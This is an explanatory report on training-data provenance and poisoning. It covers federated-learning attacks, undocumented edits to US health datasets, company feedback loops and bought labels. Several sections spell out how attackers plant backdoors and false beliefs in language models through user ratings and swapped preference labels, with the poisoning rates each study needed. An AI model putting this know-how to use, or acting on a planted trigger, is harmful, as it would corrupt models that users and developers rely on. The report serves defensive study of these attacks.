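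### Three malicious devices in ten

Al-Masri tested several defences on ten simulated devices, three of them malicious. The devices trained a model to sort small photographs into ten categories, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Each device had a different mix of photographs, much as different people's watches collect different data.

The malicious devices sent large random numbers in one test and the reverse of their honest update in another. In a third, stealthy attack, they altered their updates only slightly, staying within the normal variation between honest devices. The table shows the model's final accuracy, averaged over five runs. FedTether is Al-Masri's own method.

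| How the server combines updates | Random noise | Reversed updates | Stealthy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.4% | 55.1% | 68.1% |
| Median | 71.3% | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| FedTether | 72.4% | 60.0% | 68.5% |

The median protected the model from random noise but did worse than plain averaging against the other two attacks. Neither method is therefore a safe choice for a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect.

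FedTether calculates a score, z, for how much further an update is from the median than is usual in that round. It then multiplies the device's normal influence by:

exp(−2 × max(0, z − 3))

An update with a score of 3 or less keeps its full influence, so ordinary differences between people are not penalized. An update with a score of 4 keeps about 14% of its influence, and one with a score of 5 keeps about 2%.

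The attackers in this experiment didn't coordinate or adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew the rule could keep each update's score below 3 and lose no influence. Al-Masri argues that such an update could do only limited harm, but leaves coordinated attackers and tests on physical devices to future work. The results are for overall accuracy, which a backdoor might not reduce.

An attack can do much more damage when a larger share of devices is malicious. *XFED* (2026) reports that, with a defence called SignGuard in place, its measure of damage rose from 22.47 when 5% of devices were malicious to 73.22 at 20%, where the model was nearly unusable. In a fleet of five million wearables, 5% would be 250,000 devices, more than any ordinary owner could control. Someone who hijacked the manufacturer's software updates might be able to control that many.

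A different defence, FLTrust, did stop the attack in *XFED* by using a small set of trusted data on the server. To use it, a developer would have to collect and check some data centrally, even though federated learning is meant to leave the data on people's devices.

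## Government databases and public records

People often use government data as a standard for checking other sources. Chung and Rohr, for example, assessed a cheap air sensor by comparing it with an official monitor. People prefer government data for its credibility, accuracy and objectivity, according to *Availability of Federal Data* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress. But an agency's name on a dataset identifies only the publisher. The content may come from doctors, contractors, companies or members of the public.

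### Who writes official data

Government data comes in four broad kinds, and developers have trained models on all of them.

| Kind | Purpose | A model trained on it | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative records | Running a service, such as tax or healthcare | life2vec, which predicts events in people's lives from Danish health and employment registers | Clerks, doctors and employers |
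| Official statistics | Describing a population or an economy | Income predictors trained on the Adult dataset, from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey | Survey respondents, interviewers and statisticians |
| Scientific measurements | Recording physical conditions | WeatherNext 3, trained partly on readings from airport weather stations | Instruments and the staff who maintain them |
| Public registers | Making filed documents public | The Comma language models, trained on the Common Pile, which includes US patents | Applicants, companies and citizens |

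An official record is easier to trust when few people can change it. *Sex, gender, and sociodemographic factors associated with repeated prescription refills*, a study of patients with chronic pain, took each patient's sex from Quebec's health insurance records. The researchers considered this field reliable because residents couldn't ask to change the sex on their birth certificates until 2022, and the study's data ended in 2020. Patients therefore couldn't have changed the field, though a clerk could still have entered it incorrectly.

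Many people outside an agency can contribute to its official statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures inflation, supplements the data it collects with purchased data files and crowd-sourced data, according to Marketplace's *Federal data has been disappearing under Trump* (2025). Contractors also collect data for US agencies. The government owns what they collect, as Chris Marcum, a former senior statistician at the White House budget office, explains in Library Innovation Lab's *Libraries and public access to federal data* (2026). A developer may therefore see only the agency's name on data that a contractor collected.

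### How a false filing becomes an official record

Suppose a company applies for a patent on a new tablet containing the pharmacist's painkiller, and the application describes a dangerous dose as safe. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, often before an examiner has decided whether to grant it. The published document carries the office's name and an official number. Examiners consider whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, but they don't repeat the applicant's experiments. US rules also let applicants describe experiments nobody has carried out, provided the text doesn't present them as completed.

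A dataset builder then copies the office's files. The application is written in fluent technical English, so spam and quality filters would probably keep it, and the builder would correctly record the patent office as the source. A matching hash wouldn't reveal the false dose, just as it wouldn't reveal a false edit in a Wikipedia snapshot.

Patent applications cost money and name an applicant, which discourages anyone from filing false ones in bulk, but public comments on proposed regulations are free. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal US net-neutrality rules were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. The people responsible wanted to influence the Federal Communications Commission, not a model. Many of the comments were identical, so a developer who removed duplicates would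 have eliminated most of them. A campaign that used a language model to vary the wording would be much harder to filter out.

Developers can reduce this risk by recording who wrote each document as well as which agency published it. They could then keep an agency's own regulations and drop the public's comments on them. This is less useful for patents, where the applicant writes nearly all of the text.

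### Undocumented changes to US health datasets

An agency's own staff can change records that outsiders can't. A US Department of Veterans Affairs dataset on veterans' use of healthcare in 2021 stayed the same from its publication in 2022 until 5 March 2025, when someone renamed its "gender" column "sex" and made the same change in the title and description. The dataset's change log was still empty on 1 May.

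The example comes from *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), published in The Lancet. *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025) describes the method. Freilich and Kesselheim began with catalogue entries that showed a modification date between 20 January and 25 March 2025. The entries came from the department and two other agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Health and Human Services. After removing duplicates and datasets refreshed at least monthly, they had 232 datasets. They compared each one with an older copy, usually from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that stores past versions of web pages. They looked for changes in wording and did not check the numbers.

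Mather (2025), in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, quotes the main results:

| Result | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially altered | 114 | 49% of the 232 examined |
| "Gender" changed to "sex" | 106 | 93% of the 114 altered |
| Change to a classification or category, such as a column header | 89 | 78% of the 114 |
| Change to a description, such as a tag or introduction | 25 | 22% of the 114 |
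| Change logged or otherwise indicated | 15 | 13% of the 114 |

The researchers started with entries that already showed a recent modification, so the 49% figure doesn't mean that agencies altered half of all federal health datasets. *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, from The Journalist's Resource, notes that the sample may also be unrepresentative because many datasets had no archived copy to compare. It reports that 72% of the changes came in March. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the descriptions more consistent, because the old ones had used both words for the same data. These edits may have improved the labels, but users still needed a record of them.

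The agencies had not confirmed or explained the changes when the study came out. Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that staff were complying with an executive order that President Trump signed on 20 January 2025. The order requires federal employees to use "sex" and not "gender" in all applicable policies and documents. *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown* (Galvin, 2025) reports that the order's stated aim was to restore "biological truth" to the agencies. Agencies have also made the same substitution openly. When they proposed it for their regulations, the public could comment, and EPPC (2025), a conservative think tank, published comments in support.

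The problem was that 99 of the 114 altered datasets had no record of the changes. There is no evidence that anyone edited the datasets to influence a model, so this was not data poisoning.

Changing a column heading from "gender" to "sex" can mislead a developer even if every number stays the same, because some people answer differently depending on which one a survey asks for. A developer who combined a 2022 copy of the dataset with a 2025 copy might treat the two headings as different variables, or take answers about gender as a record of sex. Without a log of changes, they couldn't tell whether the agency had changed the label, the survey question or both.

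The US statute on open government data requires agencies to list their datasets and give the date of the latest update, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it doesn't explicitly require them to keep earlier versions available. Data.gov, the national catalogue, gives a cryptographic hash for each dataset but no history of earlier hashes. Users can check that their file matches what the agency offers today, but they can't tell from the catalogue whether the agency changed it last month.

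### Datasets that disappear

Agencies also removed data altogether. Officials told health agencies to take down web pages "promoting gender ideology" within 48 hours of 29 January 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *46% of CDC surveillance databases paused in 2025*. The CDC removed 203 databases between 21 January and 11 February, The Journalist's Resource reports. A court order led agencies to restore most of the data they had initially removed, according to Galvin.

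Across the government, agencies removed about 3,000 to 4,000 datasets from public access, according to Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*, which summarises a 2026 report by Marcum. In many other cases, they took down the tools for exploring the data but left the data online.

Data.gov's dataset count is a poor measure of these losses. It fell by about 2,000, from roughly 305,000, in late January 2025. But the site is a catalogue of links, and an entry can remain after the agency has deleted the dataset. The site's software collects new entries from the agencies about once a day. If an agency grouped five datasets into one collection, the count used to fall by four although nothing had been deleted. The latest version of the site counts each dataset in a collection separately, which probably explains some of the rise from about 364,000 in December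 2025 to over 500,000 by May 2026.

A government dataset can stay online after its agency stops updating it. Jacobs and colleagues found in October 2025 that updates had paused for 38 of 82 CDC databases previously updated at least monthly, according to HealthDay's *Long pauses in CDC surveillance databases may compromise public health decision making* (2026). The files of a paused database still download normally, so a developer could train on old figures without noticing. The American College of Physicians' *Nearly half of CDC surveillance databases have halted updates* recommends that each database display its update status and the reason for any pause.

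In April and July 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that a hiring freeze had forced it to suspend or reduce some of its price collection, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Federal Data Are Disappearing as Statistical Agencies Face Budget Cuts*. Users at least knew when and why the data might have become less accurate.

### Which copy is authentic?

Libraries and volunteers have made their own copies of federal data. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab made the largest, copying more than 311,000 datasets linked from Data.gov (*Announcing Data.gov Archive*, 2025). The Data Rescue Project, a volunteer group, had saved over 2,000 datasets from more than 90 government offices by March 2026 (Kellam, 2026). Marcum estimates that Data.gov lists only about a tenth of what agencies hold, so much federal data probably has no such copy.

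Copies of government datasets protect against loss, but they also let more people alter the data. Hardy points out in *Replication of government datasets and the principles of provenance* that users have to trust everyone who copied, stored and distributed the data, as well as the agency that produced it. An attacker could publish an altered dataset and describe it as a rescued copy.

Harvard's software attaches a digital signature, a timestamp and details of the source to each dataset. Anyone can use the signature to check that a file is unchanged since Harvard signed it, even if they got the file from somebody else. The signature doesn't prove that Harvard copied the government agency's file accurately, or that nobody at the agency had altered it beforehand.

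Comparing copies from different organisations can help detect both errors or alterations by an archive and changes by the agency itself. Hardy notes that government records on paper were almost impossible to forge because so many legitimate copies existed. If Harvard's copy matches one that the Internet Archive made separately, an error or alteration by either organisation is much less likely. The comparison can reveal a change by the agency only if the copies were made on different dates, since copies made after the change would match.

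If an archived copy differs from the agency's current file, the dates show which version is older but not which is correct, since the agency might have fixed a mistake. A developer can establish what the agency published on a particular day, but needs the agency's explanation or independent evidence to decide which version to use.

The comparison also depends on the copies being independent. The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that the Internet Archive could become a single point of failure because so many preservation efforts rely on it. Freilich and Kesselheim found most of their older versions in the Internet Archive.

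### Opening government data for AI

Governments are now preparing more of their data for AI developers. In June 2026, the UK launched its National Data Library, a £100 million project to turn the country's open-data website into "a single trusted gateway", as Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) reports. The project is partly intended to support AI development, according to the UK government's *National Data Library* (2026).

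The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) recommends that departments publish change logs, track versions, record where data came from, and log who has accessed or changed it. These measures would have helped users of the altered US health datasets. A checklist for development teams covers whether they could reconstruct a training dataset exactly. The environment department's data platform already restricts access to individual tables and columns, with full logging. The National Archives has put new emphasis on backups that nobody can alter, partly in response to the cyberattack on the British Library in 2023.

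The guidelines don't call for published hashes or digital signatures, so someone who gets a government dataset from another website may have no easy way to confirm that it matches the official file. A change log depends on staff to fill it in, and the one for the veterans' dataset was empty. Signing a log would make later tampering with its entries easier to detect, but it wouldn't ensure that staff record changes.

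*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) recommends that governments treat public datasets as part of the national-security attack surface. Agencies would require provenance records and integrity controls when they create a dataset, instead of waiting until a model trained on it is deployed.

Some of the UK work gives AI systems live access to official data instead of training them on it. The National Archives has tested this with legal data, and early evidence suggests that it considerably improves the systems' answers, according to the Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026). Such systems also pick up the archive's corrections without further training.

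Official data also has to be easy for software to use. *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (Horton, 2026) describes a prototype of the library that the Open Data Institute, a UK non-profit, built with more than 100,000 public datasets. The Stack's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* reports that when AI agents couldn't get the newest version of one dataset through the official interface, they searched the web and used less reliable statistics instead. Poorly maintained official data can therefore lead AI systems to use sources that many more people can tamper with.

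Official US guidance from January 2025 requires agencies to describe each dataset's variables and state when they last updated it, but includes no rules for keeping old versions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require agencies to keep earlier versions available until their scheduled disposal, and to use hashes to verify that files haven't changed. If agencies published a hash for every version, a developer could identify which version a model was trained on, even years after the agency replaced it.

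## Company records and user feedback

Companies train models on their own records, including payments, support tickets, documents, source code, chat logs and the ratings people give to a chatbot's answers. They often combine these with datasets they buy and labels they pay people to write. Because only the company holds its own records, someone who doubts them seldom has an archived copy to check, as they might with a government dataset.

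### Who writes a company's internal data

Company records often contain data from outsiders. Customers write support tickets, suppliers send invoices and job applicants send CVs. Fraudsters add to a bank's records with every payment they make. If nobody reports a fraudulent payment, the bank will probably store it as genuine, and a fraud detector trained on those records may learn to let similar payments through. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines several ways to poison models trained on sequences of transactions. It notes that earlier research mostly dealt with attacks on finished models and often overlooked training data.

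Source code can also have outside authors. In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from 24 April it would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, unless they opted out. The data includes the code around the user's cursor and the suggestions they accept. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories in storage, but it may train on code that Copilot processes while someone is working in one. When a maintainer with an individual Copilot plan opens a stranger's proposed change in an editor to review it, that code could enter the training data even if the maintainer rejects the change.

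### What three AI providers train on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat individual users differently from business customers. The table summarises OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (which has a separate version for business customers), and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and terms for Workspace, its office software.

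| Provider | Chats of individual users | Data of business customers | When somebody rates an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May be used unless the user opts out | Not used by default | The whole conversation may be used, even if an individual user has opted out |
| Anthropic | May be used unless the user turns the setting off | Not used by default | The whole conversation may be used, including a business customer's |
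| Google | Used while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Not used without the customer's permission | For individuals, up to 24 hours of chats may be used, even with the setting off; Workspace ratings don't train the models behind Workspace's AI features |

These defaults keep most corporate data out of the providers' models, but an attacker can still open a personal account and leave training switched on.

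Business data and text written by outsiders can enter training data through user ratings. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, leaves out files from connected services such as Google Drive unless a user copies their contents into the chat. If an employee pastes in a supplier's email and then rates the answer, the supplier's words could end up in the training data. Administrators at companies that use Claude can turn ratings off.

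The terms change often. Anthropic used to train on personal chats only if users opted in, but it now does so unless they opt out, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). For users who allow training, the company also extended how long it keeps chats from 30 days to five years (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). A chat that someone plants today could therefore enter a training set years later.

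In October 2026, Meta's new business terms allowed it to crawl websites associated with business accounts on its platforms, according to a Nieman Lab report quoted in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026). Meta had paused its new training terms by 5 November, according to *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026).

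### From a support ticket to a fine-tuning set

A company can also train models on its own records. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe how Airbnb did this with customer support. In a pilot, 40 support staff annotated more than 5,000 cases as part of their normal work. Suppose an online pharmacy copied the process, and a customer wrote in to claim that the company's leaflet allows twice the safe dose of the painkiller. The ticket would go through these steps:

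1. The system searches the company's documents and past cases, and a language model drafts two replies.
2. A member of staff picks the better draft, decides whether to use it, gives a reason and marks which documents were relevant or missing.
3. A language model looks for conflicts between these annotations and what the customer was actually told, and people check a sample.
4. Automatic filters remove weak examples. At Airbnb, a language model acting as judge removed 14.3% of the examples for the search models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.
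5. The company retrains its models on the remaining examples, and the new models help to answer the next customers.

The customer writes the question but not the reply, so the model would learn to repeat the false dose only if a draft reply contained it and a staff member approved the draft. Pharmacy staff would probably notice a dangerous dose, but they might accept a false claim about the refund policy. The automatic judge is a weaker check because it scores how closely a reply follows its prompt. The customer's message is presumably part of that prompt, so a reply that accepted the claim could score well.

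Testing might not expose the problem either. Zhao and colleagues trained on the earliest 90% of their data and tested on the latest 10%. If similar tickets arrived throughout and staff kept approving the replies, the false claim would appear in both the training and test data, and the model could score higher for repeating it.

Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning. Fifty tickets would be about 1% of the Airbnb pilot. But the researchers wrote both the prompts and the model's answers. A customer can only try to influence the answers, so an attack through tickets would probably take many more attempts.

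### Learning from users in a loop

Airbnb trains each new model on reactions to the previous model's replies. The pilot shortened each round of this process from about three months to weeks. The shorter rounds make the models more useful but give the company less time to notice a bad example before training on it.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is often cited as an early case of a poisoned loop. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and within hours it was repeating users' racist remarks and then producing its own. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The company apologised but didn't explain the exact weakness, Lee reported in *Tay* for the BBC. It is therefore unclear whether the abuse changed what Tay had learned or whether Tay was mostly repeating text that users had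 just sent it, which would not be data poisoning.

The attacks on Gmail's spam filter were a clearer attempt to poison training data. The filter learns partly from users' reports of whether a message is spam, so spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences, lists at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't give how far any of them shifted the filter.

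Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. A per-user limit makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because criminals can buy accounts in bulk. Before launching a retrained filter, a company should also compare its decisions with the old filter's on the same messages, and test it on a fixed set of carefully chosen messages. Google still learns from user reports. *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* says Google may use anonymised or aggregated spam reports from Workspace customers to improve its spam protection.

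### Steering a shared model through ratings

People who rate a chatbot's answers can only approve or reject them, so many developers have assumed that ratings affect a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could teach a shared model something false using only prompts and ratings.

In their attack, the user's prompt makes the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and the user approves the answer when the false one comes up. The provider later trains the model on these ratings together with everyone else's. The training methods in the study use this quantity:

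r = log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer before training)

Training makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The model has to give the false answer some of the time so that the attacker can approve it. But it shouldn't give it every time, because an answer that already has a probability of 99% can hardly become more likely, while the probability of one at 50% can almost double. The attack works only if the change carries over to ordinary questions that don't ask for a random choice.

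The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. Of the 2,000 rated answers in each training set, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The researchers then had the model choose between a sound answer and the attacker's, and also asked it open questions.

| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's answer chosen, out of two | Open questions |
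|---|---|---|
| Facts about an animal that doesn't exist | Rose from 5% to 65% | Model kept to its original answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Model kept to its original answers |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. As Souly and colleagues also found, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 of the attacker's ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

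The results for false facts are much less alarming than they look in the middle column, because people normally ask a chatbot open questions. When asked open questions about the invented animal and the financial news, the model still gave its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings came from the attacker. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but no ordinary user could supply half of a large provider's ratings.

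The result for code is more worrying. After only 200 malicious ratings, the model responded to open requests with code that didn't check whether a program had connected to the genuine website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows with a new claim. However, they tested only one type of insecure code.

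The training method also made a large difference. The figures in the table come from KTO, which trains a model on individual approvals and rejections. With DPO, a common alternative that uses pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was about 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in open answers. This looks much weaker than the effect with KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

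The researchers simulated the ratings rather than attacking a commercial chatbot, so they couldn't test any safeguards its provider might have. If a provider limited each user to ten ratings, for example, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 200. A filter could probably also catch many of the prompts because they are unusual, although an attacker could try to disguise them.

Ordinary users also give wrong ratings, through carelessness or annoyance, but these are probably less harmful than targeted tampering. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the preferences used to train a reward model, which scores answers for use in later training. Reversing preferences at random had little effect, but reversing ones chosen for their relevance to safety made the model worse at judging safety. At some of these percentages, its judgement of ordinary chat stayed about the same. An attacker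 would need access to the stored dataset to choose which preferences to reverse, and an employee might have that access but a user wouldn't.

More training on the same poisoned data doesn't remove the poison's effect. *DPOison-VL* (2026) trained a small model that handles both images and text on preference data, 8% of which was poisoned, and the attack still worked after five passes through the data. Each pass included the poison again, so the result doesn't show whether later training on clean data would have removed the effect.

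### Losing track of where data came from

Companies can lose track of where their data came from through ordinary work, without an attacker. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees at the chipmaker NVIDIA. One database stores the assistant's answers and another stores employees' ratings. Software converts both to a common format, adds further information and puts the result in a central store. Anyone working from the central store needs the two original databases to check whether the conversion was right.

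The NVIDIA team collected 495 negative ratings in three months. It checked 250 of them for cases where the assistant had misinterpreted a question while rewording it, and found eight (3.2%). The team then expanded the faulty questions it had analysed into 5,000 synthetic examples for training and testing. If those eight cases were the only starting point, each produced about 600 examples on average. The team could find the examples based on a malicious complaint only if it had recorded which complaint each example came from.

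Copying files between teams causes similar losses. Before its pilot, Airbnb used spreadsheets to prepare some of its support logs for training. A spreadsheet exported from a database usually contains the current values but not the history of who changed them. If someone then corrects a few cells and emails the file to another team, the recipients can't tell the corrections from the original data.

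A merger can separate a whole database from its edit history. Suppose an online pharmacy that records tablet strengths in milligrams buys a rival that records them in grams. An engineer imports the rival's 200,000 records and multiplies each strength by 1,000, so 0.5 becomes 500. The pharmacy's database now lists the engineer as the last person to edit every imported record, all on the same day. The earlier history stays in the rival's old system, which the pharmacy may soon switch off.

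If somebody later changes one of those strengths from 500 to 5,000, a colleague who notices may assume the import went wrong and correct the figure without investigating. Comparing the database with a backup from the rival wouldn't help much, because the conversion changed all 200,000 strengths. Carlini and colleagues had the same difficulty with LAION-400M, where 175 million harmless changes could have hidden a few malicious ones. A company that keeps the original file and a note of the conversion can repeat it and investigate only the records that still don't match.

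AI providers also remove some provenance information to protect their users. Anthropic separates ratings from the user's identity before using them. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their history. A provider can still limit the number of ratings from each account before it removes the identities. But if it later discovers that an account belonged to an attacker, it may be unable to find and remove that account's contributions.

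## Data bought, labelled or generated by others

A company whose own records are too few or too narrow can get training data from others, but each supplier lets people the company has never met alter that data. An online pharmacy that wants a chatbot for questions about medicines might download questions and answers from a public website and buy old support emails from a broker. It might also pay a labelling firm to have pharmacists compare draft answers, and use another company's model to write thousands more examples.

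### What a buyer can inspect

Anyone with an account can upload files to dataset hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub. A downloader gets the complete files and can usually see when the uploader changed them, but must rely on the uploader to say where the contents came from.

Brokers sell records that somebody else created. According to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), the data supplier Mercor has begun looking for start-ups that have closed or been acquired, to buy their code, Slack messages, emails, Google Drive files and Zoom meetings. If a figure in one of those emails looks wrong, it may be hard to check because the company may no longer exist.

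Labelling firms recruit people to write example answers or judge a model's answers. One such firm, Mercor, hires contractors including lawyers, doctors and writers, and pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). An AI developer that contracts with Mercor may know little about the individual doctor who approved an answer.

| Supplier | What the buyer can inspect | What the buyer has to trust |
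|---|---|---|
| Dataset host | The files and usually their upload history | The uploader's account of where the data came from |
| Data broker | The records as delivered | That nobody altered them before the sale |
| Labelling firm | The finished labels, and a sample that someone else labels again | Who made each label, and whether they followed the instructions |
| Generating model | The text, and the model's behaviour if the buyer has access to it | Which model wrote the text, and what instructions and training it had |

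The NSA advises buyers to sign a dataset digitally when it arrives and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the dataset contains no known compromised data. The signature guards only against later changes. Because the certificate covers only problems the supplier knows about, a supplier can honestly provide one without checking the data thoroughly.

### Missing licences and lost sources

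*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. It looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, then compared that licence with the entries on three websites.

| Website | No licence listed | Same category as the auditors found | More permissive than the auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
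| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The auditors found no licence for 30.7% of the datasets, so more than half of the datasets that each website listed without a licence did have one.

The last column includes many blank entries as well as wrong ones. Of the 505 Hugging Face datasets it covers, 217 had no licence listed on the website, although their authors had restricted how people could use the data. Another 164 were listed with a commercial licence where the auditors could find no licence at all. The other 124, about 7% of all the datasets audited, were listed with a licence that was clearly looser than the authors' own. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

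Licences and source records are easily lost when people copy and repackage datasets, so a missing licence is not a sign of tampering. Large collections often cited the papers behind their datasets without listing where the text came from, so volunteers went through about 500 papers to trace the sources. Even then, 7% of the datasets contained text from web pages that the dataset creators hadn't identified.

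The audit covered popular fine-tuning datasets in 2023, so its rates may not apply to pretraining data or privately purchased data. The problem extends to finished models, since most of the model releases in Islam and Zaman's 2026 audit didn't adequately disclose which public datasets the developers had used.

### Incidents at labelling firms

In March 2026, Mercor, a major supplier of training data, suffered a supply-chain attack, which reaches a company through software or services it gets from others. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to a Wired report that 茄子 summarises. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also attributes the loss of Meta's business to the breach. There is no documented evidence that the attack altered training data.

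The breach matters beyond Meta because many developers use the same few suppliers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and about 91% of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. An intruder who could edit labels at such a supplier might alter the post-training data of several competing companies.

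In October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* reported an accusation that Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor, had spied on the people who train AI models for it. The accusation is about the treatment of workers, not falsified labels. But a labelling firm does need some record of who made each label to find a dishonest worker's other labels.

### How a preference label changes a model

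Many of the labels that developers buy are preferences between two answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe how developers train on them in reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The developer fine-tunes a model on example conversations.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person marks the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores.
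4. The original model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, training tries to reduce this quantity, known as the loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(score of rejected answer − score of preferred answer))

Suppose the reward model scores an answer with the correct painkiller dose two points higher than one with double the dose. If the labeller picks the correct dose, the loss is about 0.13, so training changes little. If the labeller picks the double dose, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order without the labeller having to write anything false.

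A swapped label is also hard to recognise because honest annotators disagree. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference data is noisy even without tampering, because the task is difficult, experts are scarce and annotators differ systematically.

### How many poisoned labels it takes

Rando and Tramèr tested whether a malicious labeller could plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences and Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In some of the examples, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the harmful answer became the preferred one.

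Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safe answer higher in about 73% of tests. After poisoning, this fell to 42.5% for prompts containing the trigger but stayed at about 74% for other prompts, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The final chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the labels (roughly 2,100 comparisons) were poisoned. In the last stage of training, the attacker can no longer choose which answers the model is trained on. The model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the reward model can give it a high score. Poisoning 3% of the labels was enough when the attacker targeted a single topic, or when the developer ran the last stage twice.

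A single worker would rarely supply 5% of a large dataset, but a subcontractor could. The experiment also assumed conditions that helped the attacker: nobody checked the labels, the same person wrote each prompt and judged its answers, and the developer used the same prompts in both stages.

Newer work has reported effects at lower rates. *SAFER* cites a 2024 study by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO, and another by Wu and colleagues in which swapping 0.3% of the labels could manipulate a model. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, which may explain why planting a backdoor this way takes less poisoned data.

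A model can also learn the poisoned comparisons without behaving much differently elsewhere. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. One, based on Pythia, favoured the attacker's answer in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs before training and 98.7% afterwards. The other, based on Qwen, went from 1.3% to 99.6%. But on new prompts, the models produced the attacker's kind of answer much less reliably. Both also improved on a test of helpfulness, so a buyer who judged the dataset by that test would probably have approved it.

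The order of training matters too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the example answers used for fine-tuning produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but DPO on clean preference data then deactivated it. Clean preference data from one supplier may therefore counteract poisoned examples from another. Developers can't rely on this, because the backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived clean preference training and the other stages of post-training.

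### A favourite animal hidden in numbers

A careful reader can spot a wrong dose in a generated answer. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that generated data can also pass on a model's traits without containing any sign of them that a reader would recognise, which they called subliminal learning.

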